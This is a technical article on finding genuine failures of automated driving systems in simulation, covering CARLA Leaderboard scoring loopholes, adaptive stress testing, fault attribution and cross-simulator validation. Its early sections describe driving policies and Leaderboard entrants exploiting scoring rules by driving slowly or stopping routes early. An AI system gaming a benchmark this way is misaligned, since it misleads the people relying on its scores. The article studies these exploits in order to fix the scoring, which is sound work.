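The CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark that ranks driving systems, has had several scoring gaps. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* lists no penalty for driving slowly. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe how slow driving made pedestrians irrelevant to the benchmark. The original PlanT planner performed as well on the benchmark as the expert it had learned from, although it drove unnaturally slowly and ignored pedestrians and stop signs. Version 2.0 added a penalty for falling behind nearby traffic, which CARLA assesses after each quarter of the route. Exceeding the speed limit still isn't an infraction.

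CARLA does not count a collision with another vehicle if the ego vehicle is stationary. This is reasonable when another car runs into the back of the ego vehicle at a red light, but the exemption also applies when the ego vehicle pulls out across oncoming traffic and stops just before the impact. A tester can stage both collisions and compare the scores. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed recordings of stationary collisions from their training data so that their policy would not learn from drives that CARLA had wrongly scored as clean.

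A broader check is to score deliberately bad drivers: one that never moves, one that crawls, one that holds full throttle and one that stops halfway. If any comes close to a competent driver's score, the scoring rules are flawed. The driver that stops halfway would have exposed a flaw that affected the Leaderboard for years.

### The gain from stopping early

Suppose that each vehicle collision multiplies the score by 0.6, the value in both older versions of the rules, and that a full route brings four collisions spread evenly along it. A car that completes a fraction x of the route then scores

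100 × x × 0.6⁴ˣ

Finishing scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or 13. The score peaks at 18 if the car stops at x = −1/(4 ln 0.6), or 0.49. The car gives up about half of the route but avoids about two collisions, which would have cut its score by almost two thirds. If collisions happen at random with the same average rate, stopping early helps less. The best stopping point is then 63% of the route, for an average score of 23 against 20 for finishing. If collisions are evenly spaced, stopping early raises the score whenever a full route would bring more than about two collisions.

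In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) showed, both mathematically and with a real policy, that stopping early can raise the Driving Score. They had trained TransFuser++, which drives from camera and lidar data, to imitate a rule-based planner. On CARLA's long validation routes, they estimated that the policy's infractions multiplied its score by 0.43 per kilometer. At that rate, stopping after 1.18 kilometers, about 11.5% of the route, maximizes the score. When they made the car stop after 1.5 kilometers, its average Driving Score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while its route completion fell from 68.5% to 11.5%.

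None of the good submissions on the Leaderboard 2.0 test server had completed more than about 18% of its routes on average. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of these systems stopped early, deliberately or not. The CARLA team has stated that participants were ending runs early to raise their scores and had begun to optimize the stopping point instead of the driving. Low completion alone wouldn't prove intent, since a poor driver can also get stuck.

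Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalized Driving Score, which multiplies route completion by a penalty based on infractions per kilometer. If a car keeps driving equally well, its penalty stays constant and its score rises in proportion to the distance completed. They also made the individual penalties harsher to keep scores in their previous range. Gerstenecker and colleagues report that TransFuser++ scores 4.94 on this measure without early stopping. With early stopping, it scores only about 2, judging by the averages that Zimmerlin and colleagues give.

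The current rules no longer reward early stopping in the worked example. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, replaces the repeated multiplication with

penalty = 1/(1 + sum of coefficients for all infractions)

A vehicle collision has a coefficient of 0.70, so four collisions give 1/(1 + 4 × 0.70), or 0.26. The table compares the rules for the same car on a 10-kilometer route, using the original 0.6 factor for the normalized score.

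| Scoring rule | Finish the route | Stop at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 and 2.0 | 13 | 18 |
| Normalized Driving Score | 82 | 40 |
| Leaderboard 2.1 | 26 | 21 |

Under version 2.1, the Driving Score always rises with distance if collisions are evenly spaced. But a car that can predict where the danger is can still score higher by stopping early. If it has driven 70% of the route without an infraction and is certain to hit a vehicle in the rest, it scores 70 by stopping and 59 by finishing. Policies can sometimes predict danger this way in CARLA, as the parked-car scenario showed. The older versions also remain available, and scores from 2.0 and 2.1 aren't comparable, so readers need to know which version produced a Driving Score.

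### Errors nobody has thought to test

An inventory covers only the rules someone has written down. Fu and colleagues say that earlier simulation-based testers assumed the collision detector was perfectly accurate, so they had no reason to check it. The Leaderboard's designers closed the loophole for slow driving in version 2.0 but kept the multiplied penalties, and participants then found that stopping early raised their scores. Checks based on broad physical rules help with such omissions. For example, a check for overlapping objects can catch a collision bug even if nobody has guessed its cause.

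A tester can also use search to find errors in the simulator, as *ICSFuzz* does for the collision sensor. It starts from typical crashes, such as hitting the car ahead, and changes factors like the collision speed in small steps, looking for a crash that the sensor misses. It stops when too many variants no longer crash. Compared with DriveFuzz using the same oracle, it found 10 to 20 times as many missed collisions and was 20 to 70 times faster. The same approach works wherever two measurements of the same quantity should agree, such as the commanded and actual steering. For scoring rules, a short training run can reveal exploitable errors if someone watches what the highest-scoring policies do.

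Two people who list errors separately can roughly estimate how many they have both missed. If one lists 12 errors, the other lists 10 and they have 6 in common, the usual estimate of the total is 12 × 10/6, or 20. Together they have found 16, which leaves about 4. The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent and that all errors are equally easy to find. But both people will tend to notice the obvious errors and overlook the obscure ones, so the true number is probably higher.

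## Setting up a failure search that excludes impossible and unavoidable crashes

A search can return useless failures even in a simulator with no known errors, because the search also chooses how other road users behave. A tester can restrict what those road users may do, and can narrow the oracle so that only some crashes count as failures. Adaptive stress testing, the method behind the crosswalk case, illustrates why a search needs both restrictions.

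### How adaptive stress testing works

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward at each step. The search program makes the decisions, and the car under test is part of its environment. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that finding the most likely failure also puts an upper limit on the probability of any other failure in the scenario.

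*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* applies this to a car approaching a crosswalk at about 11 meters per second. Each time step works as follows.

1. The search picks six numbers for each pedestrian: accelerations along and across the road, and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity (two each).
2. The simulator moves the pedestrian and gives the car the distorted measurements.
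3. The car smooths the measurements and adjusts its speed. It follows a version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead.
4. The simulator reports whether the car has hit a pedestrian and how unusual the search's choices were. The search receives its reward.

The search controls everything random in the simulation, so replaying its choices reproduces the crash exactly.

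| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| Time runs out without a collision | −10,000 − 1,000 × final distance between car and pedestrian |
| Any other time step | −log(1 + M) |

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the chosen accelerations and sensor errors are from their averages. If only one of the six numbers differs from its average, M is the size of that difference in standard deviations. The averages are all zero, so a pedestrian who walks straight ahead at a steady pace adds nothing to M. The separate distance term lets the search identify which of its early, unsuccessful runs came closest to a crash.

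This likelihood penalty ranks crashes but doesn't exclude any. In the published runs, the penalties for each crash totaled between 1.7 and 161, while a run without a crash receives a penalty of at least 10,000. The search will therefore return a crash that involves very strange pedestrian behavior if nothing more ordinary leads to a collision. To forbid a behavior, a tester has to set a hard limit on the search's choices.

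The formula can also make the search favor one large disturbance over several small ones that are more likely. Suppose one plan disturbs a pedestrian once by four standard deviations, and another disturbs her four times by one standard deviation. Under a normal distribution, each disturbance lowers the log-probability by M²/2, so the four small disturbances are about 400 times as likely. But the penalty is 1.6 for the single large disturbance and 2.8 for the four small ones, so the search favors the plan in which she swerves suddenly. Koren and colleagues recommend a penalty proportional to the log-probability, which here means using M²/2.

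The paper compares two solvers, the algorithms that choose the disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and explores the promising branches further. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. In a scenario with two pedestrians, the neural network needed about 1 million simulator steps and the tree search needed about 1.6 billion, which accounts for 100 repeated runs. In one of the two single-pedestrian scenarios, the step counts differed by only about a factor of two. The neural network found the more likely crash in all three scenarios.

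Only one of the three scenarios exposed a fault in the car. In that scenario, the pedestrian started farther from the road and walked almost straight into the car's path. The car did not respond to her until she stepped into the road, which left it little time to react. This crash had a total penalty of only 1.7. In the other two scenarios, a pedestrian turned toward the car and was at fault, according to the paper.

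A low penalty is a good sign only if the pedestrian model is realistic. The crosswalk model assumes that pedestrians hold their course on average, even when a car is coming. Koren and colleagues warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario and can get stuck on one kind of solution.

### Counting only crashes where the car responded improperly

Corso and colleagues changed the definition of a failure so that the car had to be at fault. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them. RSS defines a minimum safe distance between a follower and whatever is ahead of it:

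d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

Here v₁ is the follower's speed, v₂ is the leader's speed and ρ is the follower's response time. During that time, the follower may accelerate at up to a. It must then brake at b or harder, while the leader may brake as hard as B. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Corso and colleagues set the acceleration a to 0.1 g and the braking deceleration b to 0.7 g. They set the response time ρ to zero because their simulated car had no built-in delay. With these values, a car traveling at 50 km/h toward a stationary object needs 14.1 meters to stop. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, it would need 22.1 meters.

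RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The required response depends on which distance became too short last. If a pedestrian is already in the car's path and the car gets too close, the car must brake. If the car is already close when the pedestrian approaches from the side, the car only has to avoid moving sideways toward her.

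The new search calculates f, the share of time steps in which the car responded improperly. A collision counts as a failure only if f exceeds a threshold that the tester sets. For runs that end without such a failure, f replaces the distance term in the reward. The published formula subtracts a multiple of f, which would steer the search away from improper driving. But the paper describes improper driving as a step toward a collision, so implementers should probably add the term instead.

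Corso and colleagues trained one search with each reward on a scenario with a single pedestrian, then drew 1,000 action sequences from each and examined the collisions. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision, and it was at fault in far fewer. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the RSS reward, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most of them the car had responded improperly for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

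### Rewarding failures that differ from earlier ones

Corso and colleagues' second change rewards variety among the crashes. The program divides each crash trajectory into the same number of segments and finds the center of each segment. It measures the difference between two crashes as the average distance between their corresponding centers. The reward for a new crash is proportional to its average difference from the best crashes found so far.

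They tested this on the scenario with two cars and two pedestrians, giving both searches the same number of iterations.

| Type of failure | Original reward | Diversity reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves into the lead car | 25 | 15 |
| Lead car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the lead car | 0 | 6 |

With the diversity reward, the search found ten failures that may point to faults in the driving software, while the original search had found none. But the pedestrian was still at fault in 15 of the 25 failures, because the reward also treats a new way of running into a stopped car as different. A diversity reward therefore can't replace a rule about fault. Corso and colleagues left combining the two to future work.

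### Calculating whether braking could have prevented the crash

A simpler rule is to check whether the car had enough room to stop. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second, a car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds travels 6.9 meters before it starts to brake. Braking at 7 meters per second squared then takes another 13.9²/(2 × 7), or 13.8 meters, for a total of 20.7 meters. If a pedestrian steps out closer than that and stays in the car's path, braking can't prevent the collision but can make it less severe.

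| Distance when the pedestrian steps out | Car's speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 50 km/h |
| 10 m | 44 km/h |
| 15 m | 32 km/h |
| 20 m | 11 km/h |
| 25 m | Stops about 4 m short |

An unavoidable collision can therefore reveal a fault. If the pedestrian steps out 15 meters ahead and the car hits her at 50 km/h, the car never braked. The RSS rule would not flag this fault if the car was already within the safe distance when she stepped out, because the rule then only requires the car to avoid moving sideways. A tester can catch this by comparing the actual impact speed with the lowest achievable one.

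The stopping distance also overstates how much room a car needs to avoid a pedestrian who keeps walking. At 1.4 meters per second, she needs about 1.4 seconds to cross a path 2 meters wide. A car that starts about 17 meters away and brakes as above takes the same time to reach her. So if she steps out between 17 and 20.7 meters ahead, the car can't stop before reaching her path, but braking gives her enough time to cross it.

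The result also depends on when the calculation starts. A crash at 50 km/h may have been unavoidable once the pedestrian appeared, but it was avoidable a few seconds earlier if a careful driver would have slowed down beside a row of parked vans. At 30 km/h, the same car stops in 9.1 meters. The check should therefore start before the danger is visible.

In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) apply a similar check to CARLA crashes between vehicles on a road with a 60 mph speed limit. They call a crash avoidable if, at any sampled moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 meters of space to the side or enough room ahead to stop. Their stopping distance is v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 meters, which assumes no reaction time. They chose these thresholds themselves and describe the result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

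With the car's target speed at the limit, 40% of the crashes found by the paper's own method were avoidable, compared with 24% for a second method and 31% for a third. Lowering the target speed by 20% raised the first two shares to 80% and 79% but left the third at 31%. The two-second window may explain part of the increase. A car at 60 mph covers about 54 meters in two seconds but needs 57 meters to stop under the paper's formula, so it can't pass the braking test for a stationary obstacle. At 48 mph, it covers 43 meters and needs only 37. A fixed window should therefore be longer than the time the car needs to stop.

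### Replacing the tested car with a careful driver

Rerunning the crash with a different driver is a more general approach than using a stopping distance, which covers only one kind of situation. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, keep the attacking vehicle's trajectory fixed and let a reference model of a careful driver control the tested car's speed along its original path. If the reference driver avoids the crash, they attribute the original crash to the driving system. Their main reference model is the Fuzzy Safety Model from UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping.

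They trained an attacker named CARS and compared it with three other methods on nuScenes, a dataset of urban driving. The careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes that CARS caused, but only 44.8%, 21.1% and 7.3% of those that the other methods caused.

The percentage of crashes avoided depends on the reference driver. Of the CARS crashes, a Japanese model of a careful driver avoided 79.7%, and RSS avoided 97.1%. All three references avoided 73.8% of the crashes, and at least one avoided 97.8%. On a German roundabout dataset, the percentage for the main reference fell to 57.5%, partly because a driver who can only brake has fewer ways to avoid a conflict from the side.

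Keeping the attacker's trajectory fixed can also make a crash look easier to avoid than it was. The attacker timed its approach to hit the original car, so a reference driver who arrives half a second later may avoid the collision without noticing any danger. A tester can check for this by shifting the car's timing slightly without adding braking. If that also prevents the crash, the reference driver's success is weak evidence of a fault in the tested system.

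### Keeping a safe maneuver available during the search

The attacker can also check for a way out before each move. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, calculate

V(s) = the lowest, over all possible driving policies, of the worst safety violation that follows from state s

The violation measure is positive if the vehicles come within 0.3 meters of each other and negative otherwise. If V(s) is zero or less, some sequence of actions from state s would still keep the car safe. Calculating V exactly takes too much computation, so a neural network trained on 300,000 recorded interactions in simulation estimates it.

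At each step, a traffic model trained on real driving ranks 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning for the attacker by likelihood. SaFeR considers only the top 20. Among those that leave the tested car a safe maneuver, it picks the one that brings the attacker closest to that car. If none leaves a safe maneuver, it picks the one with the lowest estimated V.

Cui and colleagues tested this on 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They measured how often the attacker hit a car that followed its recorded path, and how often a planner that could react avoided a crash.

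| Version of the search | Hits a car replaying its recording | Reacting planner avoids a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safe-maneuver rule | 82.7% | 52.7% |
| With the rule | 76.1% | 86.5% |

With the rule, the search found only slightly fewer collisions, and many more scenarios were solvable. But solvability was checked with a single planner, and if that planner crashes, the scenario may be impossible or just difficult for that planner. The tested system can't be used for this check, because every scenario in which it failed would count as unsolvable. A tester needs at least one other driver, preferably several with different weaknesses.

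### Limiting how other road users move

Physical limits are the easiest constraint to apply. Xiao and colleagues count a time step as infeasible if the attacker's acceleration or braking exceeds 7 meters per second squared, its sideways acceleration exceeds 3 meters per second squared, or its jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) exceeds 12.65 meters per second cubed. CARS broke these limits in 0.04% of time steps, compared with 13%, 36% and 73% for the other three methods. The highest rate came from a rule-based attacker that steers along a curve to intercept the car.

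A vehicle can stay within every physical limit and still drive in a way no one does on a real road. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) address this by turning a model that normally predicts how every vehicle will move into the attacker. They added a switch that makes up to two vehicles per scene hostile, while all vehicles keep choosing from the same set of short motions. They train an attacker by comparing the planner's score during the attack with its score when the attacking vehicle behaves normally.

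The attackers lowered the average score of seven planners on a set of hard nuPlan scenarios from 70.24 to 67.46. The scores for progress and time-to-collision fell most, by an average of 4.6 and 3.6 points. The collision score fell by only 0.4, and for two planners it improved. The attackers mostly slowed the planners down and caused close calls, with few extra collisions. This can be useful in training, and Nie and colleagues report that a planner trained against the attackers improved from 77.45 to 80.05 on the hard scenarios with replayed traffic. But the attackers may be too weak for a search meant to find crashes.

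Requiring the attacker to stay safe can also exclude senseless crashes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if it causes a collision between other vehicles while the attacker keeps a safe distance, so ramming the tested car doesn't count. They compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy search, which repeatedly samples attacks and shifts its sampling toward the ones that worked.

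| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 runs | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane platoon | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 |
| Single-lane platoon | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 |
| Multi-lane highway | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 |

On the highway, reinforcement learning found more failures per run than cross-entropy search, but each run took over three times as long. It found about 77 failures per hour of simulation, compared with about 193 for cross-entropy search. Chang and colleagues conclude that the failures from reinforcement learning were more realistic, because the attacker behaved more like an ordinary driver. But the differences between the two methods are smaller than the standard deviations across the four repetitions, so the evidence is weak.

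### Genuine failures that the constraints remove

People step into the road late, run red lights and swerve without warning, and an automated vehicle has to handle at least some of this behavior. Each constraint can therefore remove genuine failures along with the useless ones.

| Constraint | Crashes it is meant to remove | Genuine failures it can also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under a traffic model | A pedestrian swerves into the car | A child runs into the road |
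| Physical limits | A vehicle moves impossibly fast or sharply | The car ahead makes an emergency stop |
| Traffic rules and blame | Someone hits a stopped car | The car doesn't brake for a person who breaks the rules |
| Existence of a safe maneuver | The attacker leaves no way out | The car hits someone much faster than necessary |
| Learned adversary | A driver behaves like no human | A driver does something missing from the training data |

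Some of the limits above are tight enough to exclude events that can happen on real roads. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, a real car can brake at about 8.8 meters per second squared, but Xiao and colleagues count anything above 7 as infeasible. The attacker in SaFeR can't brake harder than 5, so the search never tests how the car responds to a full emergency stop ahead. Chang and colleagues' rule excludes crashes in which a driver cuts in too closely and gets hit from behind.

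The likelihood limit in SaFeR can also remove many collisions. When Cui and colleagues limited the attacker to the 10 most likely motions instead of 20, the share of scenarios with a collision fell from 76.1% to 20.3%. The scenarios became only slightly more solvable (from 86.5% to 90.1%), and the attacker's speeds only slightly closer to recorded ones. By the paper's own measures, most of the collisions that disappeared were about as realistic and avoidable as those that remained.

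Researchers also disagree about what is realistic. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) penalizes generators whose attacking vehicles often leave the road. *RCG* (2025) doesn't penalize this, because vehicles commonly leave the road in real crashes.

The tester can best answer this objection by logging every excluded crash, along with the constraint it violated, the size of the violation, and the inputs needed to replay it. A pedestrian who stepped out at 20 meters when the limit was 20.7 is a very different case from one who ran into a parked car. Where reference drivers disagree, the log should include each one's result. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that such disagreements identify borderline cases and are more informative than a single failure rate.

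The tester then reviews a random sample of the excluded crashes, using the same checks as for any other reported failure to decide whether each one is genuine. If none of 60 sampled crashes is genuine, the tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all the excluded crashes are genuine. With 1,000 excluded crashes, up to 50 could still be genuine failures, so a constraint that excludes many crashes needs a larger sample.

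A log can only include crashes that the search simulated. If the attacker can't brake harder than 5 meters per second squared, the log won't contain any emergency stops. An RSS reward causes a milder form of this problem because it steers the search away from crashes that don't count. To find out what the search misses because of these constraints, the tester has to loosen them one at a time and repeat part of the search.

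It is safer to set physical limits slightly wider than what real vehicles and people can do, and to penalize unlikely behavior rather than exclude it unless it is impossible. Rules about blame and avoidability belong in the reward for most of the search, because without them the search may return only unavoidable crashes, as it did in the original crosswalk case. Perhaps a tenth of the budget can go to a search without those rules. That search will return many useless crashes, but it can also show that the car doesn't brake for people who step out late.

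## Checking whether a simulated failure is genuine

Even a well-constrained search finds some crashes that happen only because of errors in the simulator. A tester can look for these with five checks, starting with the ones that take the least effort so that few failures need the more demanding ones.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the same test | A result that the simulator produces only now and then | An error that repeats on every run |
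| 2. Inspect the trace | A violation of a physical rule on the tester's list | An error that breaks no rule on the list |
| 3. Change the scenario slightly | A failure that needs one exact combination of values | An error that affects a whole region of scenarios |
| 4. Run a second simulator | An error in only one of the simulators | An error that both share |
| 5. Use a test track or expert judgment | Shared errors (track) or implausible behavior (experts) | Differences between the track and real traffic |

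None of these checks shows whether a better driver could have avoided the crash, which needs the avoidability tests described earlier.

### Rerunning the same test

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured how often tests in CARLA are flaky, meaning that the same test gives different results when repeated. They split the 25 routes of a standard CARLA benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes and ran each one ten times with the same driving system, TransFuser++. The number of infractions differed between runs in 31.3% of the scenarios, with vehicle collisions and route timeouts varying most often. MetaDrive, a more lightweight simulator, gave consistent results in every scenario.

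At one four-way stop in CARLA, the ego vehicle met a red car. In one run it passed safely, in another neither car could move, and in a third they collided. In a fourth, the ego vehicle got stuck, then forced its way through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

The 31.3% includes scenarios in which the count changed from, say, one collision to two, so the share that switched between pass and fail may be lower. But a search tends to pick out unstable scenarios, because it reports a failure after a single bad run. Suppose it tries 10,000 scenarios that each have a 1% chance of a random crash. It will report about 100 of them, and about 99 of those will pass a single rerun. A failure that occurs in 95% of runs will almost always recur in the rerun.

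A failure that recurs in only three of ten reruns may still be genuine, because real traffic also varies and a car that hits someone in 30% of such encounters is dangerous. The tester should record the rate and compare the failing runs with the passing ones to find where they first diverge. If they diverge because the driving software makes random choices, the software in the real car will make them too. If the cause is tiny differences in the simulator's physics, the third check measures how much the outcome depends on them.

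### Inspecting the trace

The tester applies the checks from the simulator inventory to the trace, which records every position, speed and command during the run. These include checks for overlapping objects, impossible tire forces and steering commands that the simulator didn't carry out. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a software bug had let the ego vehicle drive straight through a street barrier in one run of the scenario with the most variable results. Anyone watching the replay would notice this, but an automatic check can find it in hundreds of traces.

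A failure can be genuine even if the trace contains a violation. The car may have taken a bend faster than real tires would allow, 20 seconds before an unrelated collision. To check whether the violation caused the collision, the tester removes it, for example by lowering the speed limit in that bend, and reruns the test. If the collision still happens, the violation didn't cause it.

Some artifacts break no physical rule and show up only as a pattern across many traces. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco found a possible example in their lane-keeping tests. In BeamNG, but not in Udacity or Donkey, the car often moved into the left lane on the second-to-last segment of the road if it had just passed a sharp bend. They suspect the cause is the end of the road, which BeamNG renders differently. A tester could check this by extending the road well past the finish and rerunning the test.

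### Changing the scenario slightly

The third check changes the scenario's parameters by amounts that should hardly matter to a real car. A pedestrian who crosses at walking pace is in the car's path for more than a second. If the car hits her because it never brakes, starting her 0.1 seconds earlier or later should rarely prevent the collision. The tester can run 20 variants with small random changes to her start time, her speed and the car's speed. If 18 fail, the failure doesn't depend on an exact combination of timing and speeds, but if only one does, the failure needs a closer look.

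The changes have to be small compared with the time window in which a collision is possible. A 4.5-meter car traveling at 15 meters per second passes a given point in 0.3 seconds, so delaying it by half a second can prevent a genuine collision at an intersection.

This check also helps predict which failures will disappear in another simulator. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether two simulators would disagree about it. The roads where it predicted disagreement lay between those where the car failed and those where it passed. Simulators are therefore more likely to disagree about a failure with many passing neighbors.

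When two simulators disagree about whether a run failed, their results may differ by very little. In the emergency-braking tests by Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, a run is a failure if the car comes within 1 meter of the pedestrian while still moving. A gap of 0.95 meters in one simulator and 1.05 meters in the other counts as a disagreement, although the two runs are almost identical. The tester should therefore compare distances and impact speeds as well as pass/fail results.

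### Running a second simulator

Borg, Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) showed why a single simulator isn't enough in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*. They tested a pedestrian-detection vision system on a large set of scenarios in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. According to Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, the simulators gave inconsistent results for both the safety violations and the system's behavior.

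A second simulator is useful only if it runs the same scenario, so the tester first compares the paths of the scripted road users in both. The driving system also has to work properly in the second simulator, which is a particular problem for systems that drive from camera images, because each simulator's images look different. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco found that TCP, a system whose visual component had been trained in CARLA, failed consistently in their three simulators, so they had to retrain it on images from all three. They then ran each of their systems ten times on 16 ordinary roads in every simulator, and none failed. Without a baseline like this, a failure in the second simulator may mean only that the system was not trained on such images.

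The drawback of retraining is that the tested system is no longer quite the one that will drive on the road. A tester who can't avoid retraining should rerun the original failure in the first simulator with the retrained system before moving to the second.

### Searching in several simulators at once

A tester can also use several simulators during the search itself. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco do this with a program called MultiSim, which runs every candidate road in two simulators and gives it four scores:

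- the car's greatest distance from the center of its lane in the first simulator
- the same distance in the second simulator
- the gap between those two distances, which the search tries to make small
- how much the road differs from earlier ones, which the search tries to make large

Suppose the car drifts 2.8 meters on one road in the first simulator and 2.6 in the second, a gap of 0.2. On another road it drifts 2.9 and 0.5 meters, a gap of 2.4. The first road has the better agreement score. But a road on which the car stays perfectly centered in both simulators has a gap of zero, so the search also needs the two distance scores to find failures. At the end, MultiSim reports only the roads on which the car drifted more than 2.2 meters in both simulators.

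The earlier digital siblings method by Biagiola and colleagues combines the simulators only after the search. It runs a separate search in each simulator, then runs the roads from each search in the other simulator. It groups similar roads by number of turns and sharpest curve, and multiplies the two simulators' failure rates for each group. If the car fails on 80% of a group's roads in one simulator and 50% in the other, the combined score is 0.4. If it never fails in one of them, the score is zero. Each search may spend hours on failures that don't occur in the other simulator. The product is also better for ranking groups than for estimating the probability of failure. If the true failure rate is 50% and both simulators match it exactly, the product is only 25%.

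MultiSim's evaluation covered three lane-keeping systems: DAVE-2, a convolutional network; ViT, which uses a transformer; and TCP, which combines camera images with a planned path. For each method, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco selected up to three failing roads at random from each group of similar roads. They reran these five times in every simulator that the search hadn't used. A failure was valid only if the car failed every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in a single simulator. (A summary later in the paper appears to list the last two figures in reverse.)

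The comparison with a single simulator favors MultiSim. A failure from a single-simulator search had to recur in two more simulators, while one from MultiSim had to recur in only one more. If every additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, two would confirm 49% of those from the single-simulator search (0.7 × 0.7), close to the actual 47%. The five-out-of-five rule increases MultiSim's advantage. A failure that occurs in 90% of runs has a 59% chance of occurring in all five runs in one additional simulator, but only a 35% chance of occurring in all ten runs in two.

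The number of valid failures is a fairer measure, because every valid failure has occurred in all three simulators, whichever method found it. For DAVE-2, a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as MultiSim did with its best pair of simulators. For TCP, MultiSim found more than the single-simulator searches when its pair included Udacity. Comparing MultiSim with digital siblings on validity is also fair, because each method's failures were checked in one more simulator, but the difference is only five percentage points.

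The share of valid failures also varied widely with the choice of simulators, which the averages don't show. With BeamNG and Donkey, about 99% of MultiSim's failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only about 25% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, the figure was 80% for TCP and 55% for DAVE-2. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco suggest that BeamNG and Donkey help expose faults in vehicle control because they simulate vehicle physics differently, while BeamNG and Udacity help reveal perception problems because their rendering and camera models differ. They didn't test this explanation. With BeamNG and Donkey, using the classifier to skip roads where the two simulators would probably give different results raised the valid share for TCP from 26% to 44%, but lowered it for DAVE-2 from about 99% to 93%.

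### Combining a fast and a slow simulator

Unlike MultiSim, which treats its simulators as equals, *SimFusion* uses a slow, high-fidelity simulator as the reference and a fast one to save time. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues tested two driving systems. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, had to handle a crossing pedestrian and a car cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway.

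They ran 592 scenarios in both the fast and the slow simulator and recorded whether the verdicts matched. They then trained a classifier on these results to estimate, from a scenario's parameters, the probability that the two simulators agree. During the search, a scenario goes to the fast simulator if this probability is above 0.8 and to the slow one otherwise. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the slow simulator confirmed.

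| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Slow simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian (3 hours) | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Car cutting in (2.5 hours) | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Highway lane change (6 hours) | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion averaged about twice as many confirmed failures as the slow simulator alone and used 31% fewer slow runs. The classifier accounts for only part of this gain. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues also tested a version that chose the simulator at random, and SimFusion outperformed it by only 17% for Autoware and 22% for FrenetiX. If those percentages use the same failure counts as the table, random switching would still have found almost twice as many Autoware failures as the slow simulator alone. The counts also include many similar crashes, so the 247 failures represent fewer than 247 distinct defects.

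The paper is inconsistent about how often the two simulators agreed. Its main text gives 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but the percentages in a footnote imply about 62% for Autoware and 78.5% for FrenetiX. The figures therefore seem to be swapped in one of the two places. The main text also reports that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, while the footnote implies the opposite.

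The conflict affects how useful the classifier looks. For the crossing pedestrian, 79% of its predictions of agreement were correct. If the simulators agree on 78.5% of Autoware scenarios anyway, a rule that always predicts agreement would do about as well. If they agree on 62%, the classifier is clearly better than that rule. (Both agreement rates pool the pedestrian and cut-in scenarios, so this comparison is approximate.)

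On either reading of the footnote, about a quarter or fewer of the fast simulator's failures reproduced in the slow one. If the footnote is correct, the shares are 6.5% for Autoware and 9.3% for FrenetiX. If it has mixed up false alarms and misses, they are 11.3% and 25.4%. By the same arithmetic, the fast simulator caught about a quarter or fewer of the slow simulator's failures. These shares rest on little data, because only 1.7% of the scenarios, or about ten of the 592, failed in both simulators.

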